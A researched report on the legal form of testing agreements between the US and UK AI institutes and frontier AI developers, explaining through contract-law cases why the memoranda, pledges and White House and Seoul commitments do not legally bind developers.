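# The legal form of government–AI developer testing agreements, and why they do not bind

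## The parties, the tests and the documents

Government–AI developer testing agreements are the documents under which a public body examines an advanced AI model with the consent of its developer, the company that trains the model and decides when to release it. They cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. They mainly concern the period before release, when nobody can run the model without the developer's help. The practice took shape in Britain and the United States in 2023. By late 2026 it rested on company pledges, a summit statement, signed memoranda and a presidential order. Officials and journalists tend to call all of these "agreements", which hides large differences in what each one requires and of whom.

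### What the testers do

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates a model before its developer releases it. The developer gives the testers a way to run the model, and they set it tasks that show whether it could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network. They compare the results with those of earlier models or skilled people. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Commerce Department, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons first among the risks in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official page of the American testing body. The developer receives the findings and sometimes advice. NIST planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, according to its *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety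 Research*, the announcement of the first American agreements. The developer may then retrain the model, add safeguards, delay the release, or release it as planned.

Government testers also examine models after release, and the American agreements provide for testing both before and after. Testing before release matters more for prevention, because nobody can recall the copies once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). Even a model that stays on its developer's servers may reach millions of users within days, so if testers take a month to find a dangerous ability, users will have had access to it all that time.

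The arrangement is unusual compared with car safety testing. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, the US road safety agency crash-tests cars with dummies, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. Government AI testers have no comparable standard to apply, and they can test a model before release only if its developer provides it.

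### The two institutes

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit it hosted at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of a taskforce on frontier AI that ministers had set up earlier that year. It sits inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is part of a ministry, not a regulator with its own statute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, focused its mission more on security risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and removed bias and freedom of speech from its remit. This report calls it the UK institute under both names.

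Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration established inside NIST following an executive order of October 2023 on safe and trustworthy AI. President Trump revoked that order on returning to office in January 2025, but the institute survived. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, "re-established" it (the word used in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*) as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The office was to pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while continuing to evaluate the safety and weak points of AI systems, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025).

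The testing agency's latest name probably reflects a change in wording more than a change in policy. On 29 September 2026, Trump directed government agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the last line of The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Two weeks later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the agency's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

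The US institute now has a mix of duties. NIST describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and joint research. It is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security. It also assesses foreign models, including for backdoors, and represents the United States abroad against regulation of American technology that Washington considers burdensome. The same office therefore tests the companies' models and represents their interests abroad. This does not necessarily compromise its test results, but a regulator would not usually do both.

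The institute is small and unsettled. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News. In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director and removed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and by early November the head of NIST was filling in. In October the administration was planning to transfer three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, Reuters reported, citing the news site The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the institute's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political influence over the institute's findings, while others thought closeness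 to the president might give it more weight and perhaps more money.

The US institute's name, director and chain of command can therefore all change during the life of an agreement with a developer. By May 2026, after one such change, the institute and the two companies had renegotiated their 2024 memoranda to fit new instructions from the commerce secretary and the president's AI action plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

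Britain's institute is richer and has kept a steadier place in government than the US institute, but both depend on developers for access to unreleased models. The US institute needed no agreement with the makers to test two Chinese open-weight models, because anyone can download their weights. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and, later in the year, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. An unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic, by contrast, exists only on computers that the company controls. The institutes have to ask the company to let them test it, and the US institute has no regulatory powers to use if the company refuses.

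By May 2026 the US institute had announced memoranda with five developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The two institutes have also carried out a pre-deployment evaluation together, which NIST lists among the US institute's news.

Other parts of the US government also take part. As of May 2026, a taskforce led by the US institute included participants from more than ten agencies, among them the departments responsible for defence, energy and homeland security. Since June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, has been responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the director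 this role and names the Commerce Department, which houses the US institute, only as a department to consult.

### The documents, in order of date

Eight documents or sets of documents make up the record from 2023 to 2026.

- In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary safety commitments at the Biden White House.
- In November 2023 the Bletchley Park summit produced a statement on safety testing, which set out a shared approach by governments and developers to the testing of new models.
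- In May 2024 sixteen companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a second summit, in Seoul.
- In August 2024 the US institute announced its first memoranda of understanding, which are signed records of how two parties intend to work together, with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for early government access to the most cyber-capable models.
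- On 3 August 2026 the White House said that this framework was final, but, as Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported, it did not release the document.
- On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with the formal title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", whose four points Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, summarises.

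The companies on these lists overlap but are not identical. Meta and Nvidia, for example, signed the September accord but were not among the five developers with memoranda in May. A company's signature on a general safety pledge is therefore not evidence that it has agreed to give a particular model to a particular tester. The documents also differ in whom they address. A company makes a pledge to the public, while a memorandum is between two named parties. An executive order instructs the president's own officials, not developers.

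The August framework, one of the eight, is also hard to judge directly. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders had to rely on the June order that called for it and on what officials chose to say.

Politicians' descriptions of these documents are a poor guide to their legal effect. Trump likened the September accord to a constitution, but House Speaker Mike Johnson, who announced it with him, called it "a statement of principles" and said its commitments were voluntary (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). A statement of good intentions can be signed at a ceremony just as a contract can. It is more useful to ask what each document obliges the parties to do, how it can be ended, and whether it lets a government delay a release.

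An obligation needs a definite act, someone who must perform it and someone to whom it is owed, so words such as "commit" and "agree" are not enough by themselves. "We will support outside testing" leaves open which model, which tester and when. A promise to give a named institute access to each new model by a fixed date would be far more definite, but it would be binding only if a court or regulator could enforce it.

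The terms for ending a document matter because a promise is of little use to a tester if the developer can drop it the week before a launch. Contracts often contain a notice period or an end date, but a pledge may contain neither, and it can lapse without any formal act when a company changes its policy or a new administration loses interest. The government can also withdraw, which matters to a developer that has scheduled its release around the tests.

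An agreement can be binding without giving a government the power to delay a release, meaning the legal authority to make a developer postpone it against its will. Suppose a developer signed an enforceable contract to give a government institute every new model thirty days before launch. The institute could go to court if a model failed to arrive. But if the model arrived and did badly in tests, the contract would give the institute no say over the launch date, because it only covered access to the model. A developer may well hold a model back after a worrying test, and a government may press it hard to do so, but the government has no power to delay the release if the developer is free to refuse.

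## When a written promise is legally binding

A promise is legally binding if it creates a duty that a court or regulator can enforce. People also call a promise binding when breaking it would be shameful or expensive, as in the "morally binding" commitments that one headline attributed to the September 2026 accord. Shame and lost business may strongly influence a developer, but a government cannot ask a judge to impose them.

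A document can look official and still not bind anyone. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, published in December 2025, gives each party's legal name and address, runs for 36 months and carries the names of a secretary of state and the company's chief executive. Yet under its general terms, the whole arrangement is "voluntary, not legally binding". A private, spoken agreement, by contrast, can be a valid contract in both England and the United States, except for certain kinds of deal, such as sales of land, that the law requires to be in writing.

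"Voluntary" causes more confusion than "written", "signed" or "public" because it has two meanings. It can mean that no law forced the developer to sign, which is true of nearly every contract. A company chooses to rent an office, for example, but must then pay the rent. "Voluntary" can also mean that the developer remains free to stop after signing, in which case its promise is normally not binding. Officials who describe model testing as voluntary rarely explain which meaning they intend.

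### The elements of a contract

Courts usually enforce a promise because it forms part of a contract, and US and English courts apply similar tests for a contract. In *Goodnow v. US* (2022), the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in contract claims against the US government, listed the requirements as mutual intent, consideration, an unambiguous offer and acceptance, and an official with "actual authority" to bind the government. English courts look for offer and acceptance, consideration and an intention to create legal relations. Courts in both countries also require terms certain enough to apply.

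An offer proposes definite terms, and acceptance is agreement to those same terms. Signatures on a negotiated document normally prove both. In *Total Medical Management, Inc. v. the United States* (1997), a company had treated patients at an army hospital in Fort Knox under three signed memoranda of understanding, and the Federal Circuit accepted the memoranda as evidence of offer and acceptance. Shared expectations are not enough. The company behind a job-search website for soldiers claimed $24 million from the Army for years of support, after officials had discussed making the site the Army's main employment portal. A contract appeals board rejected the claim because the two sides had never finalised an agreement, according to a summary by the law firm Ward & Berry, *ASBCA Rejects Contractor’s $24 Million Claim for “Gratis” Performance*. Similarly, a developer and a testing institute may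 both expect to test the next model without either having accepted an obligation.

Consideration is what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise, and it need not be money. At Fort Knox, the company gave discounted care, and the Army gave free space and support staff. A testing agreement could easily meet this requirement, since the developer provides a model and the institute provides an expert evaluation.

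A pledge to the public is harder to enforce, because the public usually gives nothing in return. The famous exception is *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, an English case of 1892. The company had advertised a £100 reward to anyone who caught influenza after using its smoke ball as directed. Mrs Carlill used one, caught influenza and won her £100. Her use of the ball was the consideration for the company's definite promise. By contrast, readers do not have to do anything in return for a general pledge to develop AI safely. English law also enforces a promise made for nothing if it is in a deed, but a press release lacks the special formalities of a deed.

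English courts presume that businesses intend their agreements to be legally binding, but a clear statement to the contrary can displace that presumption, even if it is one sentence in a long agreement. In *Rose and Frank v Crompton*, in the 1920s, the House of Lords held that an arrangement between paper manufacturers and their American distributor was not legally binding because the parties had written that it was an honourable pledge and not a legal agreement. American courts do not generally require proof that the parties wanted to be legally bound, but they will usually respect a clear statement that they did not.

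Under American law, a contract must be "sufficiently definite to permit determination of breach and remedies", as the Federal Circuit put it in the Fort Knox case. The government had argued that the memoranda contained no remedy and no method for finding a breach. The court answered that the duties were clear and that damages would follow from failing to perform them, so a document can bind without a penalty clause. State courts apply a similar test. Albert's *Elements of Contract Formation in 50 States (Plus D.C.)* cites an Arizona decision that requires enough detail for a court to determine each side's obligations.

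The medical company nevertheless lost its case, because its claim depended on payment rates higher than federal regulations allowed, and no official had the authority to promise those. The judges declared the contract void from the start and reversed an award of $57,197.50. Anyone who deals with the US government bears the risk that an official lacks authority, even if the official does not know it. The Court of Federal Claims (2026) recounted a more recent example, in which a Postal Service lawyer offered to settle a claim for $180,000 and the other side accepted, but the lawyer had authority only up to $5,000. A company, by contrast, is normally bound by what an executive signs if it let the executive appear to have authority.

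In 1921 an English judge held that the British government could not make a contract that restricted its future freedom to act on matters of state. The government had assured Swedish shipowners that their ship, the *Amphitrite*, could leave a British port in wartime, and then refused to let it go. Later judges have doubted how far the ruling extends, and ordinary government contracts remain enforceable. A developer would still be unwise to treat an official's assurance as a guarantee about future policy.

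### Promissory estoppel

Under promissory estoppel, a court may enforce a promise because someone reasonably relied on it, even if nobody gave anything in return. American courts often follow the wording of the Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of the law by a body of lawyers and judges. Courts using this wording consider whether the promisor should have expected the reliance, whether it happened, and whether failing to enforce the promise would cause injustice.

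Suppose a developer promises an institute in writing that the institute will have its next model throughout March. The institute hires specialists and reserves computers, but the developer releases the model in February without handing it over. The institute could argue in an American court that it relied on the promise, but this probably wouldn't help it much. A judge may limit the remedy to the money wasted, so the institute might recover the specialists' fees but would still have missed its chance to test the model before release. Its case would be much weaker if the promise came with a disclaimer, because it is hardly reasonable to rely on a promise that the developer has already said has no legal effect.

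The doctrine is narrower in England. It can stop someone from going back on a promise not to insist on existing rights, but it does not normally create a new right to sue. The Court of Appeal settled this in *Combe v Combe* in 1951, when a divorced woman tried to recover maintenance that her former husband had promised her. She lost because she had given nothing in exchange at his request.

A developer also could not use promissory estoppel to hold the US government to a promise in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears most large contract claims against the government but has no power to decide claims based on that doctrine. Nor does relying on a promise make it binding if the official who made it lacked the authority to do so. Military recruiters promised free lifetime medical care to people who served at least twenty years, and many served that long. In *Schism v. United States*, the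 Federal Circuit refused to enforce the promise because the Air Force secretary had no authority to make it in the 1950s, according to the Fed Circuit Blog.

### The forms in order of legal force

The weakest form is the unilateral pledge, a company's public statement of what it will do. Without a contract, nobody can sue for breach, although a pledge that misleads customers or investors may raise questions under consumer-protection or securities law. A joint political statement, in which governments and companies announce a common aim, has little more legal force, because it normally gives no party a right it could enforce in court.

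A memorandum of understanding goes further in practical terms, since it names the parties and often describes the work in detail. One example from within the US government is the U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with the Commerce Department on testing AI models. It assigns Commerce to negotiate with developers for access and Energy to evaluate nuclear and radiological threats. But its general provisions include this sentence: "This MOU does not create any legally binding obligations between the Parties."

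The verbs in the Energy–Commerce memorandum mostly match the disclaimer. The departments "intend to" cooperate, and a department that wants to leave "should" give thirty days' notice, where a contract would normally use "shall". The disclaimer also covers the exceptions, such as the statement that Commerce "will" publicly describe Energy as a partner of the US institute. British wording can be even weaker. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, which has a similar disclaimer, cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information.

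The title "memorandum of understanding" does not by itself decide whether an agreement is binding. In the Fort Knox case, the judges rejected the government's argument that the agreements were not contracts because the relevant rules did not use that word. The judges mentioned no disclaimer in the memoranda and found every element of a contract, but struck the agreements down for conflicting with the regulations.

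A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is a large step up from a memorandum that disclaims legal force. In a CRADA, a federal laboratory and an outside party combine resources for specified research. Under 15 U.S.C. § 3710a, the laboratory may contribute staff, services, equipment or intellectual property but may not pay its partner. The partner may contribute any of these, as well as money. The agency head can reserve thirty days to reject an agreement or require changes, which reduces doubt about whether the laboratory's director had authority to sign.

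Congress created the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) in 1986 because many federal laboratories thought they lacked clear authority to work with companies. In 1989 it prohibited agencies from disclosing trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from a CRADA partner. Legislators had concluded that companies were staying away mainly because they feared freedom-of-information requests would expose their secrets, according to the legislative history in the Court of Federal Claims' *Spectrum Sciences and Software, Inc. v. The United States* (2008).

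Spectrum's dispute with the Air Force is an example of enforcement. The company had spent its own money improving a conveyor on which the Air Force assembled bombs, and signed a CRADA in October 2000 to develop the equipment further. The main confidentiality clause provided that proprietary information "shall not be disclosed by the receiving party", except to staff and contractors who needed it for the project and were bound in writing to keep it secret. Air Force officials used Spectrum's information to write the specifications for a replacement conveyor and gave the information to competitors, one of which won the contract. The court found that the Air Force had repeatedly breached the agreement.

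The Court of Federal Claims then held a separate trial on damages, at which Spectrum's expert put the loss at $1,721,373 or more and the government's expert put it at $477,008 (*Spectrum Sciences and Software, Incorporated v. The United States*, 2011). The judge awarded Spectrum more than $1.2 million (Brush, *Spectrum Wins $1.2M From Air Force Over Info Release*, 2011). The agreement does not have to involve payment. In another case, the same court agreed to hear a claim that the Marine Corps had broken a no-cost CRADA by publicly disparaging its partner (Crowell & Moring, *Damages Available For Government Breach of CRADA*, 2010).

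The US institute's consortium, formerly the AI Safety Institute Consortium and now the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, is open to organisations that can contribute expertise, products, data or models. NIST requires the participants it selects to sign a CRADA, so a member has a contract, unlike a developer with only a disclaimed memorandum. The contract binds the member only to what the text specifies, which need not include access to unreleased models. A formal agreement with NIST may also exclude regulatory use of the tests. For example, NIST's ARIA programme evaluates models that companies submit, and the *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference* rules out testing for "operational, oversight, reporting, or certification purposes".

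Contracts involving public money usually contain more detailed duties. In a procurement contract, the government buys something under a large body of purchasing rules. An "other transaction" is a more flexible federal agreement outside the usual categories of purchase, grant or loan. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), a set of templates for AI research projects, requires the company to reach dated milestones, and the department pays only after accepting the work. If the company breaks the terms, the department can demand a correction and eventually terminate the agreement. The agreement is valid only if the department's agreements officer signs it. Either party can end it without cause on thirty days' notice, so a binding agreement may still be easy to leave.

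A statutory licence has the greatest force because it does not depend on a promise. Legislators prohibit anyone from carrying out an activity without permission, and a regulator decides who receives permission and on what conditions. The owner of an American nuclear power station, for instance, needs a federal licence to operate it. The regulator can refuse, suspend or revoke the licence and can punish anyone who operates without one. Unlike every other form described here, a licensing requirement applies even if the company declines to sign an agreement.

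### Two hard cases

One part of a document can be binding when the rest is not. Suppose a developer and an institute want a flexible, non-binding memorandum about testing, but the developer will not show its model to anyone who is free to leak the details. They can write that the memorandum creates no legal duties except those in its confidentiality clause. A court would then apply the usual tests to that clause. The developer discloses information and the institute promises secrecy in return. If an authorised official has signed, the clause may well be a contract, even though the plan to test models is not.

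Drafters can also put the binding terms in another document. The U.S. Department of Energy and the Commerce Department left the protection of proprietary information to separate agreements that their lawyers would negotiate when necessary. The UK government's memorandum with Google DeepMind allows for other binding agreements and prohibits processing personal data without a binding agreement on data sharing. Someone who reads only the published memorandum may therefore miss the enforceable terms. The court in *Rose and Frank v Crompton* similarly held that the individual orders the manufacturers had accepted were binding, even though the general arrangement covering them was not.

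Careless drafting can combine a promise that each side "shall" keep secrets with a disclaimer covering the whole document. A contract claim would then be doubtful. Other law would still protect the developer to some extent, since US federal employees can commit a crime by disclosing trade secrets without authority and English courts can protect confidential information without a contract. In such a document, the government's duty to keep the developer's secrets may well be the most enforceable one, while the developer remains free to withhold its next model.

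Undefined words can also make it hard to tell whether a developer has broken a contract. NIST used the phrase "major new models" when it announced access under its 2024 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. If a binding contract used that phrase without defining "major" or "new", a judge would probably have little trouble finding a breach when the developer released a much more capable system under a new name and kept it from the institute. It would be harder to classify a smaller and cheaper version of an existing model, an old model with further training, or a model that the company used internally for months before selling it.

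A judge could look at the negotiations, the industry's ordinary usage and the models the developer had handed over before. These might make the phrase clear enough to enforce, but they would not help much with a borderline model. "Access" is also vague, because it could mean two days of testing through a public-style chat window or a month of testing without safeguards. The British promise of "priority technical access" would be vague even without its disclaimer, since the memorandum does not specify how early the access must come or whom the institute has priority over.

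The institute would also have to prove a loss. Under the rules the Court of Federal Claims applied to Spectrum, the loss must be foreseeable, the breach must have caused it, and the claimant must show it with reasonable certainty. Spectrum could point to the commercial value of its designs, but an institute's dollar loss from being unable to test a model is much less obvious. The parties could avoid much of this difficulty by defining the models by a measurable threshold, fixing the number of days and type of access, and agreeing in advance on the consequences if the developer fails to provide it.

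### A checklist for reading the documents

- Who promises? Check the legal entity as well as the brand. The party that the British memorandum calls "Google DeepMind" is Google LLC. For a government, check whether the person signing had authority to commit it.
- To whom? A promise to a named institute gives that institute a possible claim, while a promise to "the public" usually gives nobody one.
- In what verbs? "Shall" and "will" suggest a duty, "intend" and "may" suggest a plan, and "commit" depends on what follows it. Then look for a disclaimer, which can override all of them.
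- In exchange for what? Look for something that each side gives because the other has promised something, such as access in return for an evaluation.
- With what remedy? Find out who could bring a claim and whether success would produce money, an end to the agreement or an order to hand over the model.

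## What companies pledged at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024

The White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024 are unilateral pledges, the weakest of the legal forms, although governments helped shape and announce them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares several ways of governing AI, also puts them in one category. Officials and executives negotiated the White House text without public debate or legislative authority. The Seoul summit made the pledges international but left them voluntary.

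Companies have continued to make such pledges since the White House accord of September 2026. In November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call and promised shutdown mechanisms, though the French safety group CeSIA complained that the document lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). By early December several developers had also agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles", which a British foundation had drafted (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

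### The White House commitments

Seven companies made the commitments on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list comes from the White House fact sheet, which AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, holds as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined them on 12 September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the pledges as "an important bridge to government action". Apple became the sixteenth company to join in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

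The July 2023 text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In brief, the companies promised to:

1. test their models through internal and external red-teaming;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models against theft and leaks;
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
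5. help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks;
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build frontier systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The eighth pledge is hardly a concession, since the companies were already in business to build such systems. The first pledge, on testing, matters most for this report.

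The companies committed to red-teaming, or adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm so that its maker can fix the weaknesses they find. The testing would cover "areas including misuse, societal risks, and national security concerns". The companies would develop a detailed red-teaming regime for all major public releases of new models within the scope of the text, drawing on independent experts in the relevant fields. They would design it with "significant attention" to five areas: whether a system makes it easier to develop, acquire or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons; its ability to find and exploit software flaws (the companies were to bear in mind that defenders can use the same ability); the effects of connecting it to tools and other systems, including physical equipment; the capacity of a model to copy itself; and societal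 harms such as discrimination.

The list of dangers is fairly specific, but the promised action is much vaguer. A company has to design a red-teaming regime and pay attention to five subjects. The text sets no minimum amount of testing and no standard that a model must meet. It also doesn't commit a company to any action after a bad result, even withholding a model that red-teamers find can help an amateur make a weapon.

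The fact sheet, which most journalists would have read first, is firmer about the timing of tests than the commitment it summarises. In the fact sheet, the companies commit to testing "before their release", and the introduction to the full text describes a duty to make products safe before the public gets them. The numbered commitment refers only to testing "for" major public releases. Testing before release is still the most sensible reading, because the companies also promise to report adversarial tests of a model's "fitness for deployment".

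The July text did not call for testing many new models. Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that this excluded new systems only as capable as GPT-4, and apparently systems built for narrower purposes.

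The word "current" makes the scope harder to apply as time passes. If it refers to the frontier as of July 2023, the commitments cover nearly every major model the companies have released since. If the frontier moves with the industry, a company has to test only when it is about to overtake all its rivals, so a company that never takes the lead never has to test. It is unclear from the text which meaning the companies intended.

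The companies that joined in September 2023 accepted a different version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. It covers any model more powerful than the company's own most advanced model, a change that *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) also records. This suited companies such as IBM, which might never lead the industry but would still release models that surpassed their own earlier ones. But the comparison is with the best model the company has "produced", whether or not it has released it. On a literal reading, a company could train a very powerful model for internal use and then sell a smaller version without testing it, even if the smaller version were the strongest on the market.

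The September text is looser in other respects. Companies need to consider the five risk areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", so Adobe would probably not have to test an image generator for chemical risks. The new version also qualifies the commitments on red-teaming and information sharing by referring to privacy laws, regulations and "contractual obligations", so a company could cite a confidentiality clause in a customer's contract as a reason to withhold information. When Apple joined ten months later, the White House did not say in its announcement which version the company had accepted.

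Neither version gives any government a right to test a model. External red-teaming is done by independent experts, and the company chooses them. A developer could hire a private biosecurity consultancy, never contact the US or UK institute, and still fully keep its promise. The companies did not promise the US government access in July 2023, though they could have. They could not have named either institute, because neither existed yet.

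Governments appear mainly in the commitment on information sharing. Its heading mentions "companies and governments", but under it companies commit to establish or join a forum for developing safety standards, and to "engage closely" with governments, civil society and academics "as appropriate", which the company decides. A government can count on receiving only the public report on a significant new model, which everyone else receives too. Companies may leave out of that report findings about dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish, which are the ones a security agency would most want to see.

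The promise to protect model weights slightly favours secrecy, because it allows access only to people whose jobs require it. Outside testers can usually still test a model on the developer's computers without a copy of the weights. But the promise shows that the companies were thinking about how to prevent unreleased models from leaking, and the text has no matching provision for giving official testers access to them. The Associated Press reported in Fortune (2023) on the day of the announcement that some of the pledges called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

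### The Seoul commitments

Ten months later, the British and South Korean governments obtained a longer pledge from a more international group. Sixteen organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists all sixteen.

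Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, when officials updated the UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They were Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai (MLex (2025)). Ten of the twenty signatories had also made the White House commitments. xAI was probably the most important of the ten that had not.

In AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories "undertake to develop and deploy" their frontier models responsibly, "in accordance with the following voluntary commitments". These commitments have a wider scope than the first White House text. They cover highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced ones, so a model that only equals them is included.

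A long sentence near the beginning of the Seoul text condenses the White House list, from red-teaming to addressing society's greatest challenges, often in the same words. Through this sentence, companies such as xAI and Mistral, which never joined the American pledge, accepted internal and external red-teaming for "severe and novel threats". The eight numbered commitments that follow are mostly new and fall under three "outcomes".

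Commitments I to V serve the first outcome, which is that organisations identify, assess and manage risks. A signatory will assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training (I). It will set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable (II), explain how it will keep risks below them (III), set out what it will do if a model reaches them (IV), and keep investing in its ability to do all this (V). The only commitment under the second outcome, accountability, is to follow the first five and assign roles and resources for doing so (VI). No outside body receives any power to check this, so the accountability is internal to the company.

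The third outcome is transparency. Signatories will tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the more detailed information with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate" (VII). They will also explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others take part in assessing their models and their compliance (VIII). Because of the words "if at all", a company could satisfy commitment VIII by stating publicly that no government takes part.

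Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it manages severe risks, by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This is the easiest promise for outsiders to check, because it has a deadline and anyone can see whether the document exists. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, identified twelve companies with frameworks. It is much harder to find out whether a company follows its framework.

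### Thresholds and home governments

The Seoul text lets each company decide at what point a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. It sets no common threshold, such as a number of expected deaths or a level of skill at hacking or biology that a model must not reach. The company must explain how it reached its decision and give specific examples. It may define the threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model. The only firm requirement for the measure is that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed the threshold.

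Governments knew there were no common thresholds. The day after the companies made their pledge, the countries at the summit set a goal of developing proposals on thresholds with companies, academics and civil society, for discussion before the Paris meeting (UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*). This plan for further talks left the companies free to set their own thresholds in the meantime.

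In practice, crossing a risk threshold usually leads to more safeguards and only rarely to a halt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes many of the actions in company frameworks as "if-then commitments". For example, if a developer finds that a model can meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it will tighten its security, restrict use of the model and monitor that use in real time. Once these measures are in place, the developer can release the model. The Seoul promise not to deploy applies only in "the extreme", when no available safeguard would bring the risk back below the threshold.

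Amazon's framework shows how one signatory turned the pledge into its own rules. In a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company cites the Seoul commitments and promises not to deploy frontier models that exceed its risk thresholds "without appropriate safeguards in place". Amazon chose the thresholds, which concern weapons proliferation, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research, and it decides which safeguards are appropriate. Its core sentence also refers only to deployment, while the Seoul signatories promised not to "develop or deploy" a model in the extreme case.

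The text also lets companies judge whether their own models have crossed a threshold. Under commitment IV, companies go ahead "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". A company that declares a threshold crossed may have to pay for expensive safeguards or miss a launch, so it has a commercial interest in finding that the model falls just short. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic faced this incentive under its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and gave it as one reason for rewriting the policy in February 2026.

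Anthropic's framework also shows how much a company can change its thresholds. Until that February, one threshold was a model able to do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. The new version replaced this and a higher threshold with a single test of whether a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) had set the threshold at either a model that could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that was probably due to automation. Each revision may have had good technical reasons, since nobody has much experience measuring such things. Still, the company could replace the definition twice in five months without any outsider's consent.

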